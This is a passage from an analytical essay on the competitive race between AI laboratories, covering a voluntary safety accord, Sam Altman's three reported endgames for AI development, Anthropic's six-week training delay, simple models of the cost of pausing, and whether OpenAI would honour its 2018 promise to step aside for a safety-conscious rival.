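
The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. The Accord leaves room for future laws but creates no new legal requirements. Trump called it "morally binding" and said AI companies should police themselves. Amodei signed it but told reporters it was only "a start", according to Basu.

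The Accord is not a commitment by Schelling's definition, because each company is as free to ignore the checks as it was before. It may still have some effect, because outside auditors could make a breach easier to notice and a company might not want to embarrass a president who can award or withhold government contracts.

The Accord doesn't require any company to slow down, let alone to stop and help a rival. Gan concludes that it would not slow the race, because each laboratory would still gain as much as before from speeding up. Its audits could reduce the danger by leading companies to put more effort into safety, but in Gan's illustrative scenario the risk stays high even after a large increase. If every laboratory used 25 per cent of its computing power for safety research instead of 5 per cent, the risk of catastrophe would fall from 75 to about 54 per cent. Under a common rule on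 speed, the risk would be about 4 per cent.

### Altman's three endings

In October Altman discussed with employees a more drastic way to end the race, in which the main laboratories would merge. The Information's *Altman Describes Three Endgames for AI* broke the story, which came from two people who knew what he had said. The fullest account is a Chinese summary of that report, 龙, in *Altman提出AI发展的三条“终局之路”*. Altman described three proposals that people in the industry had discussed:

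- An international agency would enforce safety standards, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency inspects nuclear facilities. Altman preferred this one.
- The main AI companies would merge or pool their results in an institution modelled on CERN, the European physics laboratory, which would supply new models to the countries taking part. Altman called this the "Demis plan", because Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had suggested it about ten years earlier.
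- The first company whose AI could improve itself would use its new wealth to deprive everyone else of computing power. Altman named this plan after Eliezer Yudkowsky, a well-known theorist of AI safety. He called it obviously bad and said that he had included it only for completeness.

The News International's *Sam Altman outlines 3 AI endgames, including one company dominating all rivals* (2026) quotes a description of the third plan as a way to "melt everyone else's GPUs", the chips that AI runs on.

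The merger most resembles the 2018 promise, because in both, competitors stop racing and work on one project. It avoids two of the promise's problems, since nobody has to decide who is ahead and every company can receive a share of the merged project. However, all the main companies would have to agree, and probably their governments too, while OpenAI could have kept its promise by dealing with a single rival.

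According to a second-hand report of a private meeting, Altman said that OpenAI would have to decide within a year which approach to support, and that it could not give ground to its competitors in the meantime. This is the closest he has come to addressing whether OpenAI would step aside today, and it suggests that the company would not. But he was describing OpenAI's position in October, not what it would do if a rival clearly met the trigger for stepping aside.

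### What have the companies given up?

A company that intended to race at full speed could also have praised Amodei's essay and signed the Accord. A rival can learn more from steps such a company would avoid because they are expensive.

Anthropic has taken the clearest step toward slowing down. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft. Amodei, Anthropic's CEO, said that no security incident had prompted the delay and that the company would extend it if necessary. He called six weeks "very substantial" in such a close race.

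A simple calculation gives a rough idea of how much a company loses by pausing. Suppose two companies are equally far along, and each would have an even chance of finishing within two years if it had no rival. Only one of them pauses.

| Length of the pause | Chance that the company that paused finishes first |
|---|---|
| No pause | 50% |
| 14 days | 49% |
| 6 weeks | 48% |
| 6 months | 42% |
| 1 year | 35% |
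| For good | 0% |

On these assumptions, a six-week delay lowers a company's chance of winning by about 2 percentage points, while keeping the 2018 promise would reduce it from 50% to zero. The delay would matter more if early progress gave a lasting advantage. It would halve a three-month lead.

The delay also partly served Anthropic's own interests, because stolen weights would help its competitors. A rival also can't easily check when a company would otherwise have started training a model no outsider has seen. The delay shows that Anthropic will give up something for safety, but not that it would ever leave the race, since Amodei still regards stopping altogether as "infeasible and undesirable".

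Anthropic also plans to wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on improving future models. The wait is a small sacrifice, but it delays the work that could speed up the race most.

*OpenAI's 2026 IPO Delay* (Curry, 2026) reports that OpenAI ruled out selling shares to the public in 2026 because of safety concerns, which potentially gave Anthropic more room for its own sale. Altman said that OpenAI would wait until it could "make confident safety decisions". According to Basu, it was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at the same time, so the delay did not leave it short of money or slow its research. The delay may still make its promise to step aside a little easier to keep, since a company with millions of public shareholders could find it harder to do so. Wallstreetcn, the Chinese site that published 龙's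 account of Altman's remarks, also reported in September that he was holding back a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, out of caution. A late release loses sales, but the company's researchers can keep using the model to build the next one.

### How the 2018 promise measures up

OpenAI has said that a careful rival's success could fulfil its own mission, which on paper gives it an unusually large stake in that success. It would need a large stake to justify stepping aside. Suppose that OpenAI and the leader each have a 45 per cent chance of winning, and that the leader's chance would rise to 95 per cent if OpenAI stopped competing and helped. Without a share of the prize, OpenAI would lose by helping unless it valued the leader's victory at least 90 per cent as much as its own.

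The nonprofit might value a rival's victory that highly, but the other owners have no obvious reason to. If they put no value on it and each owner's view counted in proportion to its shares, the nonprofit's 26 per cent would give OpenAI a combined stake of at most 0.26. The nonprofit also has a financial reason to keep racing, because it will receive additional shares if the company's value rises at least tenfold within 15 years. Not For Private Gain fears this will encourage the nonprofit to favour speed over caution.

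OpenAI's more recent statements suggest that it would now be less happy to see a single rival win. In *Built for broad benefit*, the company wrote that it did not want "power concentrated among a few companies". If it considers a lone winner dangerous in itself, it could even place a negative value on that rival's victory.

A share of the prize could make up for a small stake, but the Charter doesn't provide for one from the leader. With a stake of 0.26, OpenAI would need about 22 per cent of the prize in the running example, and about 34 per cent if it and the leader were almost level. A case-by-case agreement could include such a payment, though OpenAI would have to trust the winner to make it.

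Shared danger is the best reason to think OpenAI might keep its word. If every failure is a disaster, stepping aside in the nearly level race would halve the risk, from 10 to 5 per cent. With no stake or share, OpenAI would step aside if the disaster was at least nine times as bad as winning would be good. Few investors would give a disaster that much weight, but directors who may consider only the mission could easily do so if they thought human survival was at risk. They would also have to believe that the leader would use the help to be more careful, and that Google, Meta or xAI would not take OpenAI's place.

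Fear for its reputation seems less likely to hold OpenAI to the promise. Even *Their principles*, a critical commentary, calls none of the changes scandalous and remarks that companies grow up. One commentary is weak evidence of public opinion, but the promise is eight years old and vague, so OpenAI might not lose many customers by breaking it. Employees could do more damage by leaving. 龙 reports that some have privately questioned the company's commitment to safety after it dismissed three safety researchers for improperly sharing information with outside organisations. If speaking up puts their jobs at risk, employees may be slower to tell outsiders that a rival has met the trigger.

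Whether the trigger has been met might now be easier to judge than it was in 2018. If Anthropic and OpenAI both let outside evaluators work inside their companies, the same people could in principle compare the two and report in confidence to a panel. The evaluators' present job is to check safety, so both companies would have to agree to let them make this comparison. An agreement that might later require one company to stop competing could also break antitrust law. But the companies would find it easier to accept a common judge while they are only a few months apart than after one has pulled clearly ahead.
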